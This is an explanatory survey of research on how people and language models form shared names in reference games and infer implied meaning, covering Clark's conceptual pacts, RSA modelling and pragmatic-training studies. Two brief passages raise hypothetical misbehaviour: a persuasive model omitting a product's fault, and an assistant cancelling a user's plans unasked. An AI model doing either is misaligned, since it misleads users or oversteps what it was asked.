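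In conversation, a speaker offers a phrase to refer to something, and the partners correct, expand or replace it until both accept it. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs proposed this account in place of what they called the literary model of reference, in which a speaker composes a phrase alone, as if for a distant reader. Sometimes the listener supplies the words. In one of their examples, a speaker gets as far as "That tree has, uh, uh", the listener suggests "tentworms", and the speaker agrees. The partners try to keep their joint effort low, and a long first description saves effort later. Once a listener has identified a figure from the description "the one like an ice skater with a leg out behind", the speaker can say "the ice skater", because both know which figure the longer phrase referred to.

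In 1996, Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark called the result a conceptual pact, meaning a temporary agreement between two particular partners on how to refer to something. Unlike a convention, which holds across a group, a pact about the same figure may differ greatly from pair to pair. According to *Private Etymology* (2026), a paper on symbols that a person and an AI system share over a long time, listeners may have difficulty when a partner unexpectedly changes an established name. AI researchers often call pacts "ad hoc conventions", so papers that report "convention formation" in pairs are usually about pacts.

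Two partners who have formed a pact on what to call something should use fewer words over time, mostly reuse the same ones, and succeed at least as often as before. Their wording should also depend on what they have said to each other.

### Good listeners that don't shorten their own messages

In 2024, Yilun Hua and Yoav Artzi tried the game on multimodal models, language models that also take in images. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (Hua, Wang and Artzi, 2025) recounts that the models came close to human performance as listeners and could follow a speaker whose descriptions got shorter. As speakers, though, they kept giving full descriptions long after the listener had stopped needing them. Only heavy-handed prompting, such as an explicit instruction to shorten every message and keep the same words, made much difference.

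Models have little reason to be brief. Talking takes a person time and effort, and remembering a long description takes more, whereas a model can look back at every earlier message in the conversation and repeat it in full. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) point out in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* that training on human preferences also tends to make answers longer.

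Newer models behaved much the same. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, June 2026) compared 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents with 42 human pairs from an existing collection of recorded games. Both partners see a board of 20 coloured tangram pieces, but only the speaker sees which one is the target. A correct choice by the listener earns a point and the partners swap roles, while a wrong choice loses two points and the round continues. People clicked on their choice. The agents couldn't click, so each piece had a two-letter tag, which the listener reported and the speaker was not allowed to mention.

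GPT-5 played well, finding the target in 95% of rounds, compared with 99.8% for people. But when a piece came up a second time, human speakers cut their descriptions from an average of 29 words to 15, while GPT-5 only went from 72 to 69. People also needed fewer turns as the session went on, while the agents needed about two throughout. The agents made more mistakes in later rounds, when a shared history should have helped most.

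### Separating shared history from shared habits

Although the GPT-5 agents hardly shortened their descriptions, they did use the same words as their partners. This might look like a wordy kind of pact. But two speakers who have never met will both say "green" about a green crown, and two copies of one model are likely to share many more habits than that. To find out how much of the overlap came from the conversation, Wang and colleagues built artificial pairs:

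1. They took a round from one real pair, say a round in which the partners discussed the green crown.
2. They searched the other pairs for a round about the same shape at nearly the same point in the session, never more than two rounds earlier or later. Where possible, the two rounds also had a similar number of turns and the same outcome.
3. They combined the two rounds into one round of an artificial pair. Its members had both talked about the crown before, but not with each other.
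4. They repeated this for other rounds of the same two pairs, and then measured the overlap in real and artificial pairs in the same way.

If a shared history makes partners' wording more alike, real pairs should share more wording than artificial pairs, which combine speakers who never talked to each other. In real human pairs, about one in five turns contained shared wording, and the odds of such a turn were almost seven times higher than in artificial pairs. The 21 artificial human pairs had only 14 shared expressions among them. GPT-5 agents shared wording with strangers about as often as with their partners, in 98.2% of turns in artificial pairs and 97.9% in real ones.

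Wang and colleagues partly acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. The agents' turns averaged 59 tokens against 7 for people, and almost any two descriptions of that length will share some words. With scores so close to 100%, the measure could hardly detect an effect of the partner. A finer measure, the amount of shared wording in each round, was slightly higher for real agent pairs than for artificial ones in the middle rounds. The gap for human pairs may also be slightly overstated, because human rounds were matched only by the outline of the piece, while agent rounds were matched by the exact piece. So the control shows that overlapping words are not evidence of a pact between agents, but it doesn't prove that the agents took nothing from their shared history.

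The description lengths are more convincing. Nobody had told the agents or the people to be brief, yet the people halved their descriptions at the first opportunity. This comparison also doesn't depend on the later rounds, which most agents never reached because each agent session ended as soon as a speaker gave away a tag. Agent sessions lasted 20 rounds on average, whereas human sessions averaged 78.

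This experiment tested only GPT-5, but the 2025 experiment that *TRACE* cites found the same failure in five other models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Pairs from these models played the tangram game, and none formed pacts comparable to those of people.

### Training a speaker to be both brief and understood

Vaduguru and colleagues showed that models can learn the skill from simulated games. The speaker was Gemma 3, an open-weight Google model with 12 billion parameters, and the listener was another model. Each game used four images and ran for five blocks, and each image was the target once per block. In each round, the speaker produced four different descriptions of the target, and the listener guessed the target from each one. Both models could see the history of the game.

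Suppose the target is a photograph of a dog on a red sofa. The other three images show a dog on a grey sofa, a cat on a red sofa and a dog in a garden. The speaker might produce these descriptions:

| Description | Words | Listener's guess |
|---|---|---|
| "a dog lying down on the red sofa in a living room" | 12 | right |
| "a brown dog sleeping on a red sofa" | 8 | right |
| "dog on red sofa" | 4 | right |
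| "the dog" | 2 | wrong |

The shortest description that succeeds is "dog on red sofa". Call it u\*. Training prefers u\* to every other description u that is longer than u\* or that leads to a wrong guess:

(u\* preferred to u) if |u| > |u\*| or the guess from u is wrong

Here |u| is the number of words. The example therefore gives three preference pairs, in which u\* is preferred to each of the two longer descriptions and to "the dog". A method closely related to direct preference optimisation then makes the preferred description more likely in that situation. One of the four descriptions becomes part of the history, and the game continues.

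The speaker learns to shorten its descriptions because the history changes what the listener can understand, even though these comparisons never require a description to be shorter than the one in the previous block. By the third block, the listener has seen "dog on red sofa" paired with this photograph, so "red sofa" may now be enough, although at first it could equally have meant the cat's picture. If it is enough, it becomes the preferred description. Over many games, the speaker learns to be explicit with a new partner and to use shorter descriptions as the partner becomes familiar.

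The trained speakers then played with people. Over a game with photographs, messages became 41% shorter while the listeners' success rose by 16%. With tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. People also responded faster to these speakers than to models that hadn't learned to adapt. By the fourth repetition of an image, responses were 52% faster for photographs and 35% faster for tangrams. Like people, the speakers tended to drop words like "the" and "with" and keep nouns, verbs and adjectives, although the training games contained no examples of people forming pacts.

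Both parts of the preference were necessary. A speaker that learned only from success was more accurate, but its messages grew 7% longer over the game. In the example, success alone would rank the three correct descriptions equally, all above "the dog", so the speaker would not learn to prefer four words over twelve. A speaker that learned only from brevity would rank "the dog" first. When Vaduguru and colleagues trained such a speaker and paired it with GPT-5 mini, the listener did little better than guessing.

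The method has been tested only on a small, simple task, in which the model always spoke and the person always listened, with four images to choose from and a clear right answer. The researchers note that a model used to persuade people quickly could also save words by leaving out something they need to know, such as a fault in the product it recommends.

Hua and colleagues used television scripts instead of games. In a script, a character might mention "the old warehouse by the river" and later just "the warehouse". A program searched 2,000 scripts for such repeated mentions and turned them into pairs of options for training. In about 11,000 pairs, the preferred option was the short later mention rather than a repeat of the long first one. In another 10,000, it was the long form at the first mention, so that the model wouldn't start using shorthand before its partner could understand it.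 The researchers also taught the models to produce a special marker before each repeated mention, which helped them distinguish repeated mentions from first ones.

The models were tested on a word game that the scripts had not prepared them for. For instance, the speaker has to get a listener to pick "dustpan" from four household words without using any part of the word. Over six repetitions, the trained version of Gemma 2 shortened its messages by 26%, from 42 characters to 31, and a trained Llama 3.1 by 14%. The original models often made their messages longer, as did GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training also helped when the models answered questions about a document, and barely changed their scores on a general test of ability.

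People still did better, shortening their descriptions to 17 characters. But this benchmark excludes the 35.5% of participants whose wording kept changing. Hua and colleagues suspected that these participants had misread the instructions as asking for a new description each time. Vaduguru and colleagues also found some people who stayed wordy and kept changing their descriptions, and human listeners took longer to respond to them. So people typically shorten their descriptions, but an inconsistent human speaker causes some of the same trouble as a model.

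Training on scripts doesn't require a task in which a program can check whether the listener understood, so it is easier to apply to an ordinary assistant. It also qualifies Beuls and Van Eecke's argument that text leaves out the interactive side of language, since written dialogue evidently preserves enough of it to teach a model when to shorten its references. But scripts can't teach a model whether its current listener has understood. The model learns that later mentions tend to be shorter, and it may shorten them even when its partner is confused. The game-trained speaker at least learned from a listener's guesses. It also succeeded with human partners, while the script-trained models played with GPT-4o mini.

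### When one partner is a person

An assistant has to understand the names a person gives things as well as offer its own. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026), Zeng, Li and colleagues paired people and GPT-5.2 in every combination of speaker and listener. The tests, run in January 2026, included 32 human pairs, 18 model pairs, 22 pairs with a human speaker and a model listener, and 17 with a model speaker and a human listener. Each pair worked with 12 baskets that had no obvious names. In each of four rounds, the speaker saw the baskets in a new order and had to get the listener to reproduce it. The listener also had four extra baskets to rule out. The partners could chat as much as they liked.

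The human pairs behaved as Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs would have expected. They started at about 80% accuracy, passed 90% by the fourth round, and used fewer words each round. One pair came to call a basket "scary rodent". The model pairs started at 92% accuracy and fell to 77%. They used about three times as many words as the human pairs in the first round, and they didn't use fewer in later rounds.

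Pairs with a human speaker and a model listener had the lowest accuracy in the first round and didn't improve, despite using more words and turns than any other kind of pair. An earlier paper, *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication*, also found that models following transcripts of human pairs didn't get better over repeated rounds. Models seem to be good listeners when the items are easy to tell apart, like the photographs in Hua and Artzi's experiment, and much worse when the items look alike, such as a dozen similar baskets.

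With a model speaker and a human listener, accuracy began at 85% and then dropped by about 15 percentage points per round. Part of the drop occurred because the model sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order in later rounds, which lowers accuracy however good the descriptions are. The model also kept adding new details to descriptions that had already worked, so a listener who remembered the old description had to wonder whether the new one referred to a different basket.

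A month later, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) reported rather different results in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*. Their pairs played 50 rounds with ten tangrams, so each figure came up five times. The speaker sent one description, the listener chose a figure, and both learned whether the choice was right before swapping roles. The accuracy of GPT-5 pairs rose from 56% to 99% by the fourth block of ten rounds, overtaking that of human pairs. The accuracy of mixed pairs rose only from 54% to about 70% by the end.

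| | Zeng and colleagues | Jones and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.2, reasoning switched off | GPT-5, low reasoning effort |
| Task | put 12 baskets in order, four times | pick one of ten tangrams, 50 times |
| Roles | fixed | swapped every round |
| Human pairs | 80% to over 90% | 81% to 93% |
| Model pairs | 92% to 77% | 56% to 99% |
| Mixed pairs | no gain with a human speaker, steep fall with a model speaker | 54% to about 70% |

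The experiments agree about people and mixed pairs but conflict about model pairs, though the conflict is probably smaller than it looks. Zeng and colleagues had switched off GPT-5.2's reasoning so that it would reply as quickly as a person in a chat. When they tried a few model pairs with reasoning on, the decline mostly disappeared. With low or medium effort, the pairs got every basket right in the third round and 11 of 12 in the fourth. With high effort, they got every basket right in the fourth. Zeng and colleagues ran each setting at most twice and emphasise that accuracy didn't rise steadily. Still, the fall from 92% to 77% seems more likely to come from losing track of a long list than from being unable to remember a name.

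The two teams also looked for slightly different things. Zeng and colleagues expected a pact to save effort, and their model pairs saved none. The GPT-5 pairs of Jones and colleagues saved little by default, shortening their descriptions from 58 words to 56, while human pairs went from 20 words to 6. Jones and colleagues still credit the model pairs with forming conventions, because accuracy and the reuse of words both rose. They argue that the GPT-5 agents didn't come to understand each other merely because they were copies, since they failed almost half the time in the first block.

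This is a good argument that the agents learned something from their history, but it doesn't show that they learned anything specific to their partner. Two other copies of GPT-5, playing with the same ten figures and receiving the same feedback, might have ended up with the same descriptions. Wang and colleagues' control could settle this, as could swapping partners between two pairs halfway through the game.

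### What prompting changed

Jones and colleagues first suspected that the mixed pairs failed because of style. When human pairs described a tangram, 68% of their descriptions were analogies, such as "the ice skater". In GPT-5 pairs, 5% were analogies, and most of the rest either listed triangles and angles or combined such a list with an analogy. In the mixed pairs, people often proposed a short name that GPT-5 then didn't use. So the researchers wrote a new prompt telling the model to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short, and shorten them further as the game went on. For example, a description might start as "leaping dancer" followed by a list of body parts and end as just "leaping dancer".

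With the prompt, messages in mixed pairs became as short as those in human pairs, and their mix of analogies and geometry came close to the human one. Of the people who played with the prompted model, 59% believed their partner was human, compared with 12% for the ordinary version. Accuracy improved slightly, but mixed pairs still succeeded much less often than human pairs and reused fewer words.

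The new prompt also got the model to keep to descriptions that had worked. With the ordinary prompt, speakers in most speaker-listener combinations kept more closely to a description after it had succeeded, but a GPT-5 speaker with a human listener did not. This is also the combination in which GPT-5.2 kept adding needless details to its descriptions of baskets. The gap in accuracy remained with the new prompt, so neither wordiness nor this inconsistency can fully explain it.

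With the new prompt, pairs of GPT-5 agents combined short messages with high accuracy and heavy reuse. Jones and colleagues had adjusted the prompt on such pairs until the messages looked right, so the short messages were expected. The accuracy is more informative because it shows that GPT-5 agents can understand each other when they use short names.

Jones and colleagues conclude that forming a pact depends on the pair, and that partners need to start with compatible ways of seeing the figures. A person who reads "leaping dancer" has to see the dancer in the same tangram that the model did. Zeng and colleagues ran very few follow-up games, but some of them suggest the same thing. When GPT-5.2 played with Gemini 3 Pro instead of a copy of itself, accuracy ended at 50% whichever model was speaking. When it played with Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy ended at 8% with the roles one way and 62.5% with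 them reversed.

Mixed pairs can succeed, however. The speaker models that Vaduguru and colleagues trained did so with human listeners. Those games were easier, because they used four images instead of ten and most people see the same thing in a photograph. For the tangrams, the researchers first adapted the part of the model that processes images, using descriptions that people had written of such figures. This may have given the model something like a human way of seeing them, which instructions about style could not do. Researchers could test this by adapting GPT-5 in the same way and having it play the game of Jones and colleagues, with both partners taking turns to speak.

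As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of these experiments with models from late 2026. *TRACE*, which came out in September, still relied on results from 2025 models. Better models may well stop losing their place among 12 baskets. It's less clear that they'll see more of the dancers and rodents that people see in ambiguous shapes, because greater capability doesn't necessarily make a model interpret those shapes more like a person.

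### Who adapts to whom

When a person and a model come to share a name, one of them may have done most of the adapting. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, had 40 people solve puzzles with GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. In each puzzle, the speaker sees a pattern of four pieces and tells the listener how to build it from a set of 24. The same four pieces appear in four puzzles, so the pair has good reason to name them. Half of the pairs had a shared view, which let the speaker see what the listener had built so far.

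Pairs with a shared view solved more puzzles, but neither group improved with practice. The set of names both partners used shrank over the four puzzles, but the decline was statistically significant only in the group with a shared view. GPT-4.1 kept writing "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" where a person would write "the checkerboard".

Without a shared view, some people began to use GPT-4.1's own labels for the pieces. The model needed a number to move each piece on the board, and it sometimes mentioned these numbers in its messages, so people wrote instructions such as "put ID0 on 0,0". The model was sure to understand these short, exact instructions, but they were harder for people to check, because people had to remember which number went with which piece or ask for a list. Poelitz and colleagues describe this as a pact in which people adapted to the model.

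Sharing a name also didn't guarantee that the model would remember what a person wanted. In one session, a person had the model place "the cream piece with horizontal lines", then told it to rotate the piece by 90 degrees. In the next puzzle, the person used the same name and the model found the right piece but placed it unrotated, so the person had to repeat the correction.

In an experiment with an invented language, the adapting went mostly the other way. In the doctoral thesis *Collaborative meaning-making*, Kouwenhoven (2025) taught people and Llama 3 70B made-up words such as "watopo" for pictures that varied in shape, colour and number. The words had no internal structure, so nobody could work out one from another. Fifteen human pairs, fifteen model pairs and fifteen mixed pairs then played a reference game with these words, which they were free to change. The model worked from a list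 of words and meanings in its prompt, and the words on the list changed as new ones came up in the game. Its weights stayed fixed.

Model pairs tended to use the same word for several pictures and rely on context to tell them apart. In the final test, only 62% of their words were unique, against 84% for human pairs, and their words were longer. When a person was paired with a model, the vocabularies were closer to those of human pairs in length, variety and the number of distinct words. Kouwenhoven concludes that the model was more flexible than the person. This is probably because a model can follow whatever pattern its prompt contains, whereas a person has to remember the words and will drop a system that is too hard to learn.

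These results are compatible with those of Poelitz and colleagues. GPT-4.1 already had a working code for the puzzle, and people adopted it because it saved them trouble. Llama had no such code in the invented language, so human habits had more influence. If this explanation is right, a developer can affect whether people or the model adapts by choosing which labels the model first shows people.

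A more human-like vocabulary didn't make the partners understand each other better, though. Mixed pairs succeeded in about 66% of rounds, compared with 25% expected from guessing, but human pairs reached 80% by the last round. Similarly, in the tangram game, GPT-5 could sound like a person without being as easy to understand. Kouwenhoven suggests the mixed pairs might have caught up with more practice, because their success was still rising when the game ended.

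Another approach is to keep an explicit record of pacts instead of relying on the model to form them by itself. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) describes a program that listens to a human speaker and records which names the partners have settled on, which they are still negotiating and which they have ruled out. The program only listens, so it isn't a full conversation partner. But a person could in principle read such a record and correct a wrong entry before acting on it, which is much harder when the only trace of a pact is in a model's long message history.

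## Inferring what a speaker means beyond the literal words

Partners who have agreed on a name can say less to each other, but people also leave things out when they talk to strangers, who usually understand them anyway. To explain this, the philosopher Paul Grice proposed in 1975 that people in conversation follow a cooperative principle, meaning that each contributes what the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. A listener who assumes this can work out an implicature, something the speaker conveys without stating it. *Pragmatics in the Era of Large Language Models* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer who asks "Do you sell paste?" and hears "I sell rubber cement". The shopkeeper hasn't denied selling paste, but the customer can infer that the shop doesn't sell it, because a cooperative shopkeeper who did would have said so.

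Grice divided his cooperative principle into four maxims. Speakers often imply something by openly breaking a maxim, because a listener who still believes the speaker is cooperating will look for a reason.

- Quality: say what you believe to be true. A student who says "Oh, great! Another surprise quiz!" is obviously not pleased, so listeners hear a complaint.
- Quantity: give as much information as the listener needs, and no more. Someone asks Betsy how Alex's performance at a talent show was, and she replies "Alex sang a song". She says so little that the performance was probably dull.
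- Relation: be relevant. If Betsy replies "Danny's performance was excellent" instead, she probably doesn't want to talk about Alex's.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly. "Let's just say things didn't go as planned" is vague enough to suggest that the details are embarrassing.

Betsy's replies are test items from *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026). The other two remarks come from the instructions that Yu and colleagues wrote for generating test dialogues.

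### The Rational Speech Act model

Grice's account doesn't include a way to work out how confident a listener should be in an implicature. The Rational Speech Act (RSA) model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, can be used to calculate this. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) sets the model out in three steps. Here s is a state of the world that the speaker might mean, u is an utterance, and ∝ means the values are scaled to add up to 1.

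1. A literal listener keeps the states in which the utterance is true: L₀(s | u) ∝ P(s) · true(u, s). P(s) is how likely the state was beforehand, and true(u, s) is 1 or 0.
2. A speaker weighs how well an utterance would inform that listener against its cost: S₁(u | s) ∝ exp(α · [log L₀(s | u) − C(u)]). C(u) is the cost, such as the effort of saying a long phrase. The rationality α sets how consistently the speaker picks the best option.
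3. A pragmatic listener asks which state would have led that speaker to say this: L₁(s | u) ∝ P(s) · S₁(u | s).

Suppose one face has only glasses and another has glasses and a hat. The speaker can say either "glasses" or "hat". Both faces are equally likely, neither word has a cost, and α is 1, so the speaker chooses each word in proportion to the probability L₀ assigns to the intended face given that word.

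| | "glasses" | "hat" |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener's probability for the glasses-only face | 1/2 | 0 |
| How often a speaker who means the glasses-only face says this | 1 | 0 |
| How often a speaker who means the face with the hat says this | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Pragmatic listener's probability for the glasses-only face | 3/4 | 0 |

For the face with the hat, "glasses" would lead the literal listener to the right face half the time and "hat" every time. The speaker therefore says "hat" twice as often as "glasses", so the probability of "glasses" is 1/3. For the glasses-only face, that probability is 1. A pragmatic listener who hears "glasses" compares the two, and the probability of the glasses-only face rises from 1/2 to 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 3/4. The listener infers that the face probably has no hat, although the literal meaning of "glasses" doesn't rule one out.

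The result depends on the speaker's options and habits, and on the listener's prior knowledge. With α at 4, the speaker would almost always say "hat" when it applied, and the listener's confidence would be 94%. If "hat" carried a penalty of log 2, enough to halve its appeal, the confidence would be only 2/3. If the speaker had no word for hats, the confidence would be 1/2. A listener who expected the face with the hat three times as often as the other would end up undecided, provided the speaker's choices stayed the same.

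Scontras and colleagues show how the speaker's formula reflects Grice. If the literal listener starts with equal priors, it becomes

S₁(u | s) ∝ (true(u, s) / n(u))^α · e^(−α·C(u))

where n(u) is the number of states in which u is true. The truth term corresponds to Quality, the division by n(u) to Quantity, and the cost to Manner. Relation has no term of its own, though extended versions of the model represent the question that the conversation is trying to answer. In the basic version a false utterance has a probability of zero, whatever the rationality, so it can't account for the remark about the surprise quiz. Extensions deal with exaggeration and metaphor.

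Some inferences take more steps. *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (2020) gives an example with three faces: one with a moustache, one with glasses and a moustache, and one with glasses and a hat. A listener who hears "glasses" has to realise that a speaker who meant the face with the hat could have said "hat" to single it out, whereas "moustache" would have been ambiguous for the face with glasses and a moustache. The formulas give a 60% probability that the speaker means the face with glasses and a moustache. If another speaker then reasons about this listener, and another listener about that speaker, the probability rises to 69%.

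### How learning agents came to make such inferences

In the model, the researcher writes down what every word means. *Reasoning About Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers* (2016), by Jacob Andreas and Dan Klein, replaced these definitions with neural networks trained on ordinary captions. In one example, the target picture shows an owl wearing a hat and sitting in a tree. A caption about the hat would be true, but only a caption about the tree lets a person pick out the right picture. The system mentioned the tree because it predicted how a listener would respond to each caption. The researchers had not shown it examples of captions chosen for this purpose, but they had built in the step of predicting the listener's response.

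In *Emergence of Pragmatics from Referential Game between Theory of Mind Agents*, Yuan, Fu and colleagues (2020) tried to get agents to develop the inference itself through training. For example, a speaker might have to distinguish a blue sphere from a red sphere and a blue cone with a single message naming a colour or a shape. No message fits only the blue sphere, but a pragmatic listener can still infer that "blue" means the blue sphere, because a helpful speaker would have said "cone" for the cone.

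Their speaker kept an estimate of what the listener believed and, before sending a message, predicted how each possible message would change that belief. The researchers trained one agent at a time while the other stayed fixed. The speaker first learned to use a unique description wherever one existed, such as "red" or "cone". The listener, trained against this speaker, could then learn that "blue" never referred to the blue cone, so it had to mean the blue sphere. The speaker could in turn learn to rely on this inference.

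In games with seven three-dimensional objects, these agents succeeded 97.4% of the time. An earlier design, whose speaker saw all the candidates but didn't model the listener's beliefs, succeeded 88.2% of the time. In the hardest tenth of games, where the target closely resembled the other objects, the agents succeeded 94.1% of the time and the earlier design 68.2%. The agents were worse at targets that required two rounds of elimination. These came up in only 0.02% of the object games, so the agents had little reason to learn to identify them.

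The agents could reason this way and still largely keep human meanings. In a separate test, Yuan and colleagues first taught the agents what each message meant and then trained them together. With four candidates, 98.8% of the speaker's messages still named something true of the target, compared with 74.5% for the earlier design. The researchers credit the alternating training, in which one agent adapts while its partner stays fixed, because the adapting agent keeps the parts of the code that already work.

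Yuan and colleagues programmed the agents to update beliefs by Bayes' rule, and during training the listener passed its actual beliefs to the speaker. Their claim that the ability to infer unstated meaning arose without hand-designed rules is therefore only partly true. The agents learned which messages to expect for which targets, but the researchers had programmed them to treat a message as evidence.

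In *Incorporating Pragmatic Reasoning Communication into Emergent Language*, Kang, Wang and de Melo (2020) took two agents that had already invented a code and let them reason about each other before speaking and choosing, without further training. The code mostly described colour. Yellow and white objects nearly always got the message "okccc", so before the reasoning was added, the listener was right only 53.0% of the time when the two candidates had similar colours.

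An RSA version with rationality α = 1 barely helped, reaching 54.0% success after two rounds of reasoning. When both agents always picked the single best option, which RSA approaches as α becomes very large, success rose to 80.6%. A game-theoretic method, in which both agents searched for a complete plan that would work for every candidate and chose between plans by a shared rule, reached 94.0%. The speaker now sent "okdcc" for some white objects and "okncc" for some yellow ones. Both messages were already in the code, but they had been of little use until the agents reasoned about each other.

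These gains depended on each agent knowing its partner's habits exactly. When the researchers instead gave each agent a learned imitation of its partner, about 97% similar to the original, the 94.0% fell to 69.9% and the 80.6% fell to 68.6%. This suggests that the gains would also shrink in conversations between people and machines, where neither partner has a model of the other that is close to 97% accurate.

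### What each stage of training adds to a language model

Language models' training text contains human implicatures, but that doesn't tell us when the models learn to interpret them. In 2023, Laura Ruis and colleagues tested models on indirect answers that mean either yes or no, and concluded that models do much better than chance only after training on example instructions. A 22-model experiment by Yu and colleagues cast doubt on the claim that text alone can't teach pragmatic reasoning. They also repeated Ruis's test with newer base models. GPT-3 had scored 57.7%, against 50% for guessing. The OLMo-2 base models scored between 70.5% and 75.5%, and even a Qwen3 base model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 63.8%. So models now learn a good deal of this ability in pretraining, though people score about 86%.

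Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o write the pairs of replies and the reference explanations for their own test, which included the two replies about the gym. Three of the researchers checked all 1,298 results and kept the 650 that all three approved.

Model size and the amount of training text both affected performance. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model gave the better explanation in 66% of comparisons with a much smaller version trained on the same text. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on 36 trillion tokens slightly outscored a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model trained on 4 trillion.

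In the later stages, supervised fine-tuning mainly made models better at identifying what a speaker was trying to achieve. Preference optimisation improved this further and also made the explanations more sensitive to social roles and politeness. At every size tested, the preference-optimised model beat the fine-tuned one. With the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2, whose fine-tuned version had lost to the base model, the preference-optimised version won 92% of comparisons.

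Some of this last gain may come from style. GPT-4o wrote the reference explanations and GPT-4.1 judged the answers, and preference optimisation teaches models to write explanations that raters like. Human raters mostly agreed with the judge, but a well-written answer could have swayed them too. Style matters much less in a yes-or-no test, so the results for base models are more reliable than those for preference optimisation.

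### Practising with what the speaker could have said

If pragmatic inference consists of comparing what a speaker said with what they could have said instead, practising this comparison should improve the inference. Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *PRAGREST*, using a method that needs no human-labelled examples or stronger teacher model.

The model first invents short scenes, each with a question about what someone meant and a reference answer. It then grades the scenes, and the worse half is discarded. For Qwen3-14B, this left 3,000 scenes. Next, the model answers the questions with an instruction to consider what the speaker would have said if they had meant something else. The answers it judges correct become training examples with the instruction removed, so that the model learns to make this comparison without being told to. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards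 the model for answers that match the reference. The model again judges its own answers, and in a check of 100 examples its judgement agreed with people's 80% of the time.

To test whether the comparison mattered, the researchers trained a second version in the same way but with a general instruction to think about the implied meaning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen3-14B. MetoQA tests understanding of expressions that name one thing to refer to another, as when a waiter says that table six wants the bill.

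| Test | Before training | General instruction | PragReST | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PragMega (many kinds of implied meaning) | 81.7 | 84.6 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Ludwig (indirect yes or no) | 82.7 | 84.3 | 86.5 | 86.2 |
| MetoQA | 71.8 | 76.2 | 80.3 | 80.0 |

PragReST improved the average by 5.5 percentage points, and the general instruction improved it by 3.0. So more than half of the gain came from practising on implied meanings at all, and the comparison with alternatives added about 2.5 points. On PragMega the comparison added 1.2 points, less than the statistical uncertainty in either score. The overall pattern is more convincing, because PragReST beat the general instruction on all three tests with this model and also improved models from two other families.

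The comparison seems to have reduced two kinds of error. On PragMega, cases in which the Qwen3 models missed the speaker's intention fell from 40 to 22, and overly literal readings fell from 30 to 15. But the models were no less likely to read in a meaning that the context didn't support. An assistant with this weakness could annoy users by acting on requests they never made, such as cancelling their evening plans because they mentioned being tired.

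### Machines that leave things unsaid

In these experiments the model is the listener. An assistant could also save people time by leaving out what they can infer, as long as they are willing to draw inferences from a machine's words. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) tested this with 114 people.

Each participant watched four simulated drones on a screen of 24 changing numbers and had to click any number that became critical. A scene lasted about 17 seconds and contained three or four problems. Beforehand, the participant got a briefing that covered either 75% or 30% of the problems. During the scene, a voice assistant gave alerts, but it didn't have time to announce every problem.

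One group had an assistant that described each problem in full, such as "drone 3, battery low", in the order they arose. The other group had a planner based on RSA rather than a language model. If the briefing had mentioned drone 3's battery, the planner could say just "battery low" and use the time saved to warn about something else. The short message was enough because the briefing had raised P(s) for drone 3 in the model.

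After an incomplete alert, a listener going by the words alone would have clicked a correct number first 29% of the time, but participants did so 92.7% of the time. By the end of the scene, they had resolved 95.3% of the incomplete alerts, compared with 97.9% of the planner's complete ones. The inference took some effort, as participants needed 620 milliseconds longer to find the problem after an incomplete alert ended than after a complete one. But incomplete alerts were more than a second shorter, so participants still found the problem about half a second sooner, counting from the start of the alert.

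Participants with the planner caught 85.8% of all problems, compared with 78.5% for those with the ordinary assistant. Most of the benefit went to people with the shorter briefing, who caught 86.0% with the planner and 74.5% with the ordinary assistant. Although they had less knowledge with which to complete a message, they benefited more because the planner used the time it saved to warn about problems that the briefing had left out. It announced 94.1% of those problems, while the ordinary assistant announced 38.3%. With the longer briefing, the difference in problems caught was too small to be statistically reliable.

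The experiment doesn't show that incomplete messages alone caused the improvement, because the planner also chose which problems to mention and when. The planner also knew exactly what each person had been told, which a real assistant would not. Kang and colleagues' agents showed how much harm a slightly wrong idea of the partner can do. The participants' knowledge of the scene afterwards was no better with the planner, which would matter to someone handing over to a colleague. One participant felt that partial answers slowed them down, while another enjoyed working out the rest.

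### Do models infer, or recognise familiar phrases?

These test scores may not show that language models infer what a speaker means. "Can you open the window?" is such a common request that a model could learn how people respond to it without taking into account what the speaker might have said instead. If models mostly rely on learned responses like this, they'll fail when someone says something unusual.

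Attempts to train the ability give each side some support. In *Understand the Implication*, Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues (2025) trained small models on indirect answers. Some models were given only the correct yes or no, while others were given a written explanation of how to reach it. Explanations raised accuracy by 11.12 percentage points. The models trained with explanations also did 16.10% better than the others on kinds of pragmatic problem that the training hadn't covered. If models could only memorise which phrases mean yes, explanations of those phrases shouldn't have helped with different problems.

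But Park and colleagues applied a version of this method to Qwen3-8B and found much less transfer. The model's score on Ludwig rose from 80.3% to 82.8%, but the training data included a modified version of that test. Its score on PragMega fell from 73.4% to 69.8%. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Sravanthi and colleagues compared training on explanations with training on bare labels, while Park and colleagues compared the trained model with the original. Park and colleagues' model was also larger and could already reason in writing before the training. Still, the fall on PragMega suggests that the training taught the model something about one kind of question rather than a general skill.

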